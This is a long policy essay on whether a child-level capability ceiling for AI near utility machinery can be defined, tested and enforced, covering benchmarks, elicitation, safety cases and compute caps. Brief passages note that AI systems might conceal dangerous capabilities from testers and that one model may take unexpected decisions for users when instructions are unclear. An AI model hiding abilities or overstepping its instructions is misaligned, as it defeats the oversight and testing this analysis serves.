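| Six-year-olds | 65% |
| Twelve-year-olds | 88% |

These figures are rough. With 20 puzzles, each one is worth five points, so Gemini's lead over the three-year-olds is only one puzzle. All the children came from one school population, and Chen and colleagues warn that others might do better or worse. Some of the youngest may have lost interest, since 45 minutes is a long time for a three-year-old. But GPT-5.2 was about nine puzzles behind the six-year-olds, and the choice of school is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

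The proposal does not state the child's age, and the choice of age affects which models would be allowed. A limit set at the three-year-olds' average score would have excluded Gemini, while one set at the six-year-olds' average would have allowed every model in the table. The average scores of three-year-olds and twelve-year-olds differ by nearly half the scale.

Even within this one test, no single age would have described Gemini's performance. On the full set, it solved 83.3% of the puzzles about following curves through intersections, where several other models scored zero. But it solved only 20.5% of the block-counting puzzles, on which the adults scored perfectly, and 13.2% of a different kind of line puzzle, on which GPT-5.2 scored 31.6%.

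Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they reason from a description of the picture in words, which loses the exact shapes. In one puzzle, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini matched the newspaper correctly but swapped the other two, because it jumped to the wrong line at a crossing. A person would follow the line by eye or trace it with a finger.

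In about six months, the gap between the best model and the adults on BabyVision shrank from 44 points to less than four. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published scores for several newer models under its AI brand, Kimi (Kimi, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 90.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Moonshot's own Kimi K3 85.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, a later version of the model that had scored 14.2%, got 81.2%.

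The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the newer models could write and run Python programs. This probably helps a lot with pictures, since a program can enlarge a corner or trace a line dot by dot. In Kimi's tests on other visual puzzles, Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46% on a very hard set called ZeroBench, but added only about five points on a set of college-level questions. Better tools and better models probably both contributed to the rise on BabyVision. Training on similar puzzles could have helped too, as Chen and colleagues had put together 1,400 of them to study its effects.

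A child-level rule would have to cover a model together with its tools. A utility might install an assistant that does picture puzzles as well as a three-year-old, and the supplier might then switch on a tool that lets the same model do them as well as a twelve-year-old. Schools faced a similar question about calculators and settled it by saying which exams allow them.

Some researchers are trying to build models that learn more like young children. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the visual parts of the NIH Baby Toolbox, an American set of tests for very young children, into ten tasks for machines. The tasks cover spatial reasoning, memory and vocabulary. A small model that they trained from scratch did better on some of them than GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, so a larger model does not necessarily have every ability of a smaller one. The small model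 may be the nearest thing to a child-level machine, but only for vision.

### One age for two machines

The table below compares a typical seven-year-old with two machines that a water or power company might use, a simple pump controller and a current large language model that can run programs. Load forecasting, the last ability in the table, means predicting how much electricity customers will use. The entries are rough descriptions, not test results.

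| Ability | Seven-year-old | Pump controller | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adds and subtracts small numbers | Compares readings with a set level all day without a slip, but cannot do a word problem | Does university mathematics |
| Language | Chats easily and reads simple stories | None | Writes reports and translates between many languages |
| Planning | Can plan a short game or pack a school bag | None; it follows fixed steps | Can plan long technical projects |
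| Physical common sense | Has handled thousands of objects and knows that a full cup spills | None; if the level sensor sticks, it may keep pumping until the tank overflows | Can explain that a glass bottle breaks on concrete, but may misjudge a stack of blocks in a picture |
| Load forecasting | None | None | Can write a forecasting program if someone supplies the data |

Kimi describes a 48-hour run in which K3 designed a small computer chip and checked it in simulation without human help. This account supports the language model's high entry for planning.

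No single age sensibly describes the pump controller. It ranks below a one-year-old in language and above adults in patience. Averaging the two might produce an age of seven, but nobody could use that figure to predict that the controller can't read a story but can watch a tank all night. The language model has the opposite profile, with adult or better performance in most rows of the table and an odd weakness in one that children find easy. Its average might be fifteen or thirty, depending on how many rows cover mathematics.

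A rule could set a separate limit for each ability instead of one age for all of them. That seems more promising, but whoever writes the rule then has to decide which abilities to limit.

### Three ways to read the rule

Suppose a regulator lists *n* abilities, tests a machine on each, and records its scores as *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The regulator also tests some seven-year-olds and records their typical scores as *c*₁ to *c*ₙ. "No cleverer than a child" could then mean any of these:

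- **Child-level on every ability:** *aᵢ* ≤ *cᵢ* for every ability on the list.
- **Child-level on average:** the average of the *a* scores is no higher than the average of the *c* scores.
- **Child-level where it could do harm:** *aᵢ* ≤ *cᵢ*, but only for abilities that the regulator considers dangerous.

Requiring a machine to be child-level on every ability is the strictest test, because any machine that passes it also passes the other two. It would rule out almost everything useful, including load forecasting software, the model that predicts bearing failures and, taken literally, a pocket calculator. It might even rule out the pump controller, since no seven-year-old can keep a tank at the right level through the night.

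Even this version covers only the abilities on the list. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's point that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do. But machines can do things that no person can. Yampolskiy's examples include working out a password from the sound of someone typing it and using a light bulb as a microphone. A child's test would cover neither, so a machine could score below a seven-year-old on every item and still be able to steal the control room's passwords.

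Setting the limit on the average score would allow useful tools that excel at one task. A load forecaster scores zero for language, vision and common sense, so its skill at forecasting hardly raises its average. But a low average can also hide dangerous strengths. Suppose a typical seven-year-old would score 30 out of 100 on the scale in *A Definition of AGI*. (This is a guess, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not test children.) A limit set at that level would allow GPT-4, which scored 27, even though researchers had already shown that it could solve new problems in coding, medicine and law.

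A supplier could also lower an average score without making the system any safer. Switching off GPT-5's vision and hearing would bring its score down from 57 to 47 or less, but it would still be just as good at mathematics and writing, and just as able to persuade a tired engineer to approve a bad command.

The version that covers only dangerous abilities fits the proposal's purpose much better. Yampolskiy argues that an AI can be dangerous without being general if it is better than people in a few strategic areas. For a power company, those areas might include finding flaws in software, planning over long periods, deceiving people and getting access to other computers. A seven-year-old has almost no ability in most of these areas, so "child-level" would in practice mean "none", though many seven-year-olds are quite good at lying.

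This version would permit the load forecaster, the bearing model and a self-driving car that can only drive. It would keep the strongest language models out of the control room, or at least any that could find and exploit a flaw in the plant's software. However, a test might not be able to prove that a model lacks this ability.

Still, the regulator would have trouble drawing up the list, because many dangerous skills are also useful. A model that can find flaws in a controller's software could help an attacker break in or help the utility fix the flaws first. Even load forecasting could help an attacker work out which evening the grid will have the least power to spare. Harm can also come from a program with no dangerous abilities, such as the one with the misplaced decimal point, which would pass all three tests.

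### Judgement and power

Children seem harmless partly because adults lock the medicine cupboard, keep the car keys and do not let children into control rooms. A seven-year-old at the main desk of a power station could do a great deal of damage without any clever plan. The child might understand that the red button stops the turbine and press it for that reason. In the terms used for machines, children are safe mainly because they have so little authority.

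A child-level AI that operates circuit breakers would have a child's judgement but authority that a child doesn't have. It might also act thousands of times faster than a child could, and at any hour. The comparison with a child is therefore little reassurance once the system is connected to the equipment.

Limiting an AI's abilities would not give it good judgement, and greater ability does not guarantee it. Kimi warns that K3, the model that designed a chip, may make unexpected decisions for a user when it runs into a minor problem or an unclear instruction, and advises users who need firm boundaries to spell them out. K3's behaviour is a little like that of the gifted six-year-old, who has great skill but not much restraint. In a control room, where minor problems are common and instructions are sometimes unclear, this would be a serious fault, and capping K3's programming ability would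 not correct it.

For some abilities, a utility would want a minimum well above a child's level. Grid operators use diagrams in which the lines representing circuits cross many times. An assistant that loses track of a line at a crossing, as Gemini did with the apple core, might recommend opening the wrong breaker, which could kill someone if a repair crew is working on the circuit that stays live. Capping this ability at the level of a three-year-old, or even a ten-year-old, would make the AI more dangerous.

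### What the proposal should probably mean

The most sensible version of the proposal would allow an AI to be very good at one task as long as its general abilities were weak. A water company could use a model that predicts demand better than any engineer, provided the model could not write programs, hold a conversation or make plans about anything except water. This version would allow nearly all the small predictive models used near the machinery today. It would also address the fear behind the proposal, because a system that can only predict water demand cannot work out that it is being tested or talk an employee into anything.

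Such a system is almost the opposite of a child. Children are not very good at most things, but they can learn nearly anything, including languages and card games. In Aguirre's terms, a healthy seven-year-old is strongly general. A machine with a child's mind would have the generality that the proposal ought to keep out. It might also have feelings, which the other half of the proposal forbids. The Go program AlphaGo would be a better comparison, since no one worries that it will do anything other than play Go.

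This version also gives a regulator a more definite standard than an age. For each system, the regulator could name its task, set a minimum standard for performing it, and set low limits on a few general abilities such as programming, persuasion and long-range planning. These limits need not be based on children's abilities. The limit on programming might be that the system cannot write a working program, which is easier to state than the programming ability of a typical seven-year-old.

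Large language models do not fit this pattern well, because they are useful for their broad ability. A utility could still give one a narrower job, such as sorting fault reports into a dozen fixed categories. That job requires a fair amount of language ability but no programming or planning, and a small model trained only for it might do it as well as a large one.

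## Can a capability ceiling be written as a rule and tested?

A regulator that wants low limits on abilities such as programming and persuasion has to put them into words that a supplier, a utility and an inspector would all read the same way. Suppose a water utility is buying a language model to read fault reports and advise staff. The contract could set a maximum score on a named test, list things the model must be unable to do, or set a level on a general scale of difficulty. (A limit on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is a different kind of rule, because it concerns how a model is made and not what it can do.)

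### A maximum score

The simplest clause would look something like this:

> The system must score no more than 20% on [a named test of programming].

This is easy to check, but a score depends on the test as much as on the model. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of research on measuring AI, points out that the same model can score above 90% on an easy test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a harder one. A supplier would therefore have reason to suggest a very hard test. To prevent this, the utility would have to name the exact questions, not just the subject.

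Fixed questions miss some skills, though. Many programming tests use general languages such as Python, while many plant controllers run ladder logic, in which a program looks like a wiring diagram. A low score in Python is only weak evidence that a model would do poorly in ladder logic.

It is also hard to say how much safer a score of 20% is than one of 25%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so a small increase in a test score can reflect a large increase in capability. This is a bigger problem for people who plot AI progress than for an inspector, who only needs to know whether a system is over the limit. But it means that a model five points under the limit may have little safety margin.

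A regulator could instead cap a single index that combines many tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on one such index, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If the legal limit were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether that model was allowed. A single number also may not be enough to describe a model's abilities. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies of language models have found one, two or three underlying abilities, partly because each study looked at a different set of models.

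### A list of things the system must be unable to do

A clause of this kind names the abilities that worry the utility:

> The system must be unable to write a working computer program, find a flaw in the plant's control software, or persuade an employee to skip a safety step.

A plant manager can immediately see the point of this rule, but not of a limit of 155 on an index. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking progress by particular milestones instead of combining them into an overall number.

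The rule's terms are hard to define. A spreadsheet formula that adds up a week's water use is arguably a working program, and so is a numbered list of steps for restarting a pump. "Unable" might mean that the model never succeeds or that it rarely does. Persuasion is also hard to define, because an employee who wants to go home may skip a safety step after very little encouragement from anyone. The list also leaves out skills that nobody thought of, such as forging a maintenance record.

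These points matter because an operator can only break a rule that has a settled meaning. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) found that OpenAI's published plan for federal regulation never defined "severe risk", although several of its main provisions depended on the term. Khan compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

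The utility can fix much of this by attaching a test to each item. "Unable to write a working program" might mean that the model fails all 50 small programming tasks in an annex. The list then becomes a set of maximum scores, but each score stands for something the utility wants to prevent.

Testing a model's ability to persuade people or help with an attack has to involve people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes exercises in which novices work through a simulated version of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model adds. A utility could run a similar exercise with office staff and a copy of its control network. This would be slow and fairly expensive, but it would measure what matters for an assistant that only gives advice, which is how much that advice helps people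 carry out an attack.

### A level on a general scale

Test scores and lists both leave the utility guessing about tasks that nobody has tested. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by measuring tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people think, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a task is and how long it takes.

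Each task gets a level from 0 to 5 on every scale, where 0 means the task does not require the ability and 5 includes anything harder. For the knowledge scales, the levels correspond roughly to stages of education. Zhou and colleagues made levels comparable across scales with the rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) should be able to answer a question at level *l*.

| Level | Stage of education | People who could answer |
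|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Middle school | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | High school | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 |

Zhou and colleagues wrote a detailed marking guide for each scale and had GPT-4o use the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing sets of tests. Five people checked 900 of the ratings and mostly agreed with them.

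To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand, fit a smooth falling curve, and take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 in natural science.

An ability measured this way should hardly change when the mix of questions changes. Llama answered 62% of the science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if they had repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, its average would have dropped below 40%, but its measured ability would still have been 4.3. A supplier could not get a model under this kind of limit just by choosing a harder test.

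The method also predicts success on individual questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the levels and measured its predictions with AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random question the AI got right than to a random one it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 15 AI models, the AUROC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on new sets of tests. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions fell to 0.69 on the new sets.

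These are good results, but a regulator should not rely on them too heavily. For o1, the strongest model in the study, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on new sets, so the predictions were weaker for the kind of model a ceiling is meant to keep out. Microsoft's summary reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, but in the 2025 paper 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar questions, which is not the same as being right 88% of the time.

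A clause based on the scales might be:

> The system's ability must not exceed level 2 on any scale except knowledge of applied sciences, where it may reach level 4.

The exception exists because a useful assistant needs to know some engineering. The assistant might also need an exception for understanding text, since fault reports can be badly written and full of abbreviations.

The biggest loophole is in the definition of ability. A model at level 2 succeeds on half the level-2 tasks, but it will also succeed on some level-3 tasks and perhaps a few at level 4. This definition is fine for describing a model, but an attack on a control system may need to work only once.

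The scales also cover only text, so a model that predicts bearing failures from vibration readings could not take the test. None of the scales measures hacking or persuasion directly. Only about 300 of the questions mainly tested the ability to model other minds, and few resembled the work of an agent that takes actions over several hours.

The levels do not always match human ability. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a false-belief story might be level 4 for modelling other minds. By the rule of thumb, only one person in 1,000 could follow such a story, but many six-year-olds can.

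*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to correct this by tying the levels to the world's population. It starts with questions that people have already answered and uses a language model to estimate *p*, the share of the world's people who would answer each one correctly. The question's level is *L* = −log_*B*(*p*), where *B* is the base of the logarithm. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. This is more principled, but the legal limit would then depend partly on a language model's estimates for billions of people who never took the test.

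For a water utility, the list of inabilities with a test for each looks like the best of the three forms. The general scales would be more useful for choosing the tests, because they show whether a question meant to measure programming actually measures reading.

### Why an upper limit is harder to prove

Suppose the contract also sets a floor by requiring that the assistant be able to read a pump diagram. The utility can confirm this ability if the assistant reads 50 unfamiliar diagrams correctly. But if the assistant fails to write 50 programs, the utility can't conclude that it is unable to write them, because it might succeed on another day or with different instructions or tools.

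A careless tester underestimates what a model can do. Under a capability floor, the utility may then reject a good assistant, which is annoying but safe, whereas under a ceiling it may install one that is too capable. The supplier also has a reason to bring out the model's best work when the model has to reach a floor, but not when it has to stay under a ceiling.

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed later. If it has a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 300 failures the utility can be 95% confident that the success rate is no more than about 1%. But a model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The 1% limit also may not hold if the real tasks differ from the test or if the model gets more help in service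 than the tester gave it.

That last assumption often fails. Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do, and it can change the result enormously without changing the model. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and an OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. An inspector who had tested the model without those words would have badly underestimated its ability at arithmetic.

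Giving a model more attempts can have a similar effect. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on repairing real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each, and produced at least one working repair for 56% with 250 attempts. Someone still has to pick out the repair that works, but in programming an automatic test can often do that. Tools matter too. In Kimi's picture tests, access to Python doubled one model's score on the hardest set.

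Kojima's phrase probably adds little to current models, most of which reason step by step anyway. But the models Kojima and Brown tested already had the higher ability, and a ceiling based on the simplest test would have missed it. Someone may discover an equally simple trick for today's models after a utility has installed one of them.

AI systems might also conceal dangerous capabilities from a tester, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists among the problems that set AI apart from older high-risk industries. Several limited models working together can sometimes do what none of them can do alone. A plant might have separate assistants for fault reports, scheduling and purchasing, each of which passed its own test. The clause therefore has to cover the whole set of connected systems.

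### Is such a rule impossible in principle?

There are two theoretical arguments that a ceiling can't be specified or checked. In the first, Trazzi and Yampolskiy claim that fully describing the limits of human thinking would be as hard as building a human-level AI. A complete description would have to specify, for any task, whether a person could do it and what mistakes they would make. A program that could predict all this would have to model how people think, and it might be close to thinking like a person itself.

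This is a reasonable objection to a rule that says "exactly as capable as a person" or "exactly as capable as a seven-year-old", but a utility does not need an exact match. A bridge can have a ten-tonne limit for lorries even if no engineer knows the precise weight at which it would collapse. Similarly, a utility can set the rule "cannot write any of these 50 programs" without a theory of how people program.

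The other argument comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can and cannot work out. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) show that nobody could write a program that correctly determines, for every other program, whether it will harm people.

The proof begins with the assumption that such a checker exists. For any program *T*, one can build a new program that runs *T* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if *T* finishes, so checking it would reveal whether *T* finishes or runs forever. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question correctly for every program, so the checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to intelligence using Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding almost any question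 about what programs compute. No method could determine, for every possible program, whether it is superintelligent.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that works for all programs and never makes a mistake. An inspector at a waterworks has a much easier job, because they have to judge only one system and can answer "not proven", which counts as a refusal. The inspector will sometimes reject a harmless system, but the proof doesn't rule out an inspector who is too strict.

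A simple controller is easy to check against a capability ceiling. Suppose the program starts a pump when the water falls below two metres and stops it above four. An engineer can read the whole program and see that it will never write software or argue with anyone. Turing's result doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't imply that every program is impossible to analyse.

A large language model is much harder to judge, but for a different reason. A model with fixed weights, the numbers it learned in training, performs a known series of calculations for each piece of text it produces, so an inspector could in theory try every possible message. But if the model recognises 100,000 different fragments of text, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of just 100 fragments, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The inspector therefore has to test a sample and allow for what it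 might miss. The practical obstacle is the quality of the tests, which neither theoretical argument changes.

### The thresholds that AI companies set

Many of the largest AI developers already publish policies that list dangerous abilities and what the developer will do if a model acquires them. One example, given by the Frontier Model Forum, is the ability to help people who have basic technical training create and use weapons of mass destruction.

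The policies measure different things. In 2025, for instance, several companies had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's applied to a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Anthropic had one for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's referred to AI progress speeding up substantially compared with the past. A model could easily have crossed one of these thresholds and not the others, and an outside inspector would have had trouble checking any of them.

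Stelling and colleagues graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and several companies judged risk relative to their competitors.

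Stelling and colleagues graded the commitments in the companies' policies, not the companies' conduct, so a company with a vague policy may still be careful in practice. But a water utility that copied vague wording into a contract could not expect to enforce it.

These thresholds also differ from the proposed ceiling, because a company that reaches one normally promises better safeguards and can go on building more capable models. Anthropic's earlier policy came closest to a ceiling. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing mainly that it would otherwise fall behind less careful developers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from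 a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

A company and its outside evaluator may agree that a threshold has been met, but for different reasons. METR spent a few months investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company appeared to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic then said that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. A numerical definition of "dramatic" would have left less room for this difference.

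More generally, Khan found that as of June 2026 there was no standard way to evaluate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, escape control or improve itself. A water utility would care most about cyberattacks and loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concluded that researchers did not yet understand well enough how capabilities contribute to loss of control, so they recommended limiting where an AI is used and what it can access instead, with extra care in critical infrastructure.

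### Arguing that a system is incapable

The most developed method for showing that a model is below a ceiling is the safety case, the structured argument that Aguirre would require for his higher tiers. A safety case for AI can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop it from using the ability, or that it is unlikely to try. Showing that a model is below a ceiling requires the first argument, which researchers call an inability argument.

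*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that a safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. It cites a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, where much of the evidence comes from testing the model. The water utility could use the same approach for its assistant.

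Its main claim might be that the assistant cannot break into the pump controllers. Engineers would first list the ways in, and might conclude that each requires finding an unknown flaw in the controller's software. They would then make practice controllers with flaws that are easier to find than any real one is likely to be. If a skilled tester gives the assistant good tools and plenty of time, and it still finds none of the easy flaws, it probably could not find a hard one.

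Testing on easier tasks is a sensible way to build in a margin, and it means nobody has to know exactly how capable the assistant is. But it assumes that a model that fails at easy tasks will also fail at hard ones, which isn't always true of language models. Zhou and colleagues note that they may solve very difficult college mathematics and still get basic arithmetic wrong. The practice flaws should therefore be of many kinds, and some should be as hard as real ones.

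The engineers could also have missed a way in. If the assistant can ask an employee for a password, it does not need to find a flaw, and the argument fails however good the test results are. An independent reviewer should look for such gaps before looking at the scores.

Much of the evidence may also belong to the supplier. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, the company showed METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the assessment relied substantially on non-public evidence. A small water company would be unlikely to get that much help from its supplier, and it probably employs nobody who could judge the answers.

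Lee and colleagues explain why methods from aviation and nuclear power do not transfer easily. Engineers in those fields specify what a system should do before they build it, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do after they have trained it. The supplier may also update the model without telling the utility, and the safety case would then no longer describe the system in use. Neither problem applies to the simple pump controller, which an engineer can assess with traditional methods.

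For the assistant, the utility could write a narrower clause that deals with most of these problems:

> This version of the system, with all the tools and connected systems it will have in service, must fail all 300 tasks in the annex after an independent tester has spent 40 hours trying to make it succeed. Any change to the model, its tools or its connections ends this approval.

An inspector could check this clause, although the figures of 300 tasks and 40 hours are only illustrative. It guarantees much less than "no cleverer than a child" would. The utility would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier releases a new version, or keep running the old one.

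## Can a system be built that stays below the ceiling?

A utility would depend less on testing if its supplier could build a system that stayed under the ceiling by design. The supplier could use hardware too small to run a clever model, limit the computation used in training, keep certain knowledge out of the model, or build a model that does only one job. Some of these limits last much better than others, especially once the supplier starts sending updates.

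### Hardware that is too small

A small industrial controller has very little room to store an AI model's weights. Many have around 100 kilobytes of working memory, though larger ones have several megabytes. Engineers can compress a language model to four bits, or half a byte, per weight, usually with a modest loss of quality. A model with 500 million weights, which is about as small as a useful chatbot gets, then needs 250 megabytes, or 2,500 times the memory of a 100-kilobyte controller.

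The same 100 kilobytes could hold 200,000 weights, which is plenty for a model that spots unusual vibration in a pump. An engineer can confirm from the data sheet that the hardware has room for this narrow model but not for the chatbot. This is the firmest limit for an isolated device, because nobody can get around it with a prompt or a software update.

A network connection removes most of this protection. If the supplier links the controller to a data centre, the controller can send the pump's readings to a large language model and receive a command such as "close valve 3", which is only a few dozen bytes. The controller still has only 100 kilobytes of memory, but its decisions now come from a model millions of times larger. A memory limit also gives little protection on the plant's servers or even its engineers' laptops, which have room for a capable model.

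Trazzi and Yampolskiy's storage limit shows how badly outdated a looser limit can become. They set it at 10 gigabytes in 2018, with the size of Wikipedia in mind. At four bits per weight, 10 gigabytes can hold a model with 20 billion weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, takes up about 5 gigabytes when compressed. Alibaba reports that the uncompressed version answered 67% of the questions correctly on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for very strong high-school students. Most adults would probably get few or none right.

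The limit failed because a model can answer questions about an encyclopedia without storing it word for word. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's preferred figure of ten million bits has held up better. That is enough for 2.5 million weights, and language models of roughly that size can write simple stories in a small child's vocabulary but little else.

Chip makers could also build limits into the hardware. *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, describes chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, run no faster than a set speed, or stop working unless someone keeps renewing their licence. Many phones already have similar features that block unapproved operating systems. Aguirre has large data centres in mind, but a list of approved connections could in principle restrict a pump controller to its own pumps and sensors. That would block the link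 to the data centre, provided nobody at the utility can edit the list for convenience.

### Limits on training compute

A regulator can't inspect the memory of every computer, but it can try to limit training compute. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Developers often estimate that training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens, or pieces of text, takes about 6*ND* FLOP.

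Caputo (2025) explains why regulators found training compute an attractive measure. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by training them on a larger scale, which took huge amounts of hardware and electricity. Regulators could see who was buying these and roughly predict from the scale of training how capable the next model would be. A limit on compute also applies before a model exists, so nobody has to test the model to enforce it.

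The strictest detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. Aguirre would set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP and also limit how fast models run. The European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold, but it only imposes extra duties on developers who cross it.

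| Source | Amount | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Training is illegal |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, so its developer has extra safety duties |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second | The developer must report the figures |
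| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP a second | Training or running the model is illegal |

Scher and colleagues would enforce their ban by tracking AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them can do about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so a group that hid that many would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

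These limits are meant to prevent superintelligence, so they are far too high for a child-level rule. Aguirre's speed limit is a thousand times the estimate of the brain's speed that Trazzi and Yampolskiy used. By contrast, training the 200,000-weight vibration model on a billion readings would take only about 10¹⁵ FLOP. A regulator could set a much lower cap, such as 10¹⁸ FLOP, for AI near the machinery. That would be about 1,000 times the compute used to train the vibration model, but still 10,000 times below the treaty's monitoring threshold.

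### How a compute cap wears away

A fixed cap gets weaker as developers learn to do more with the same amount of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They began by putting 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 sets of tests. In their method, a model's expected score on a test is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

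where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because the tests overlap, this puts an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

They then related ability to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

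Here *k* is how much ability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, so that compute was the main difference between them. Their average estimate was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. At that rate, *F* can fall each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, without loss of ability.

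At that rate, a model trained under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could, after three years, match one that had once required 6³ × 10²⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The sixfold figure is very uncertain, however. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain each year, mainly because the three families of Meta models gave different values of *k*. One family implied about a fourfold gain each year and another about a twentyfold gain, although Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the higher figure.

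| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10²⁴ cap would allow after three years, measured by the original methods |
|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 4 times | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6 times | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 20 times | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were slightly over the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, having taken about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. With a sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency, developers could match either model within the limit in less than a year. To keep ability capped at the original level, the treaty would have to lower its limit to 10²² FLOP, where monitoring now begins, after about two and a half years.

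Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models at the limit they propose will become more capable, possibly much more so, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms. That would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since a researcher can work out a new method on a whiteboard. *Keep the Future Human* also accepts that the caps may have to be lowered, or that regulators may eventually learn very little from compute.

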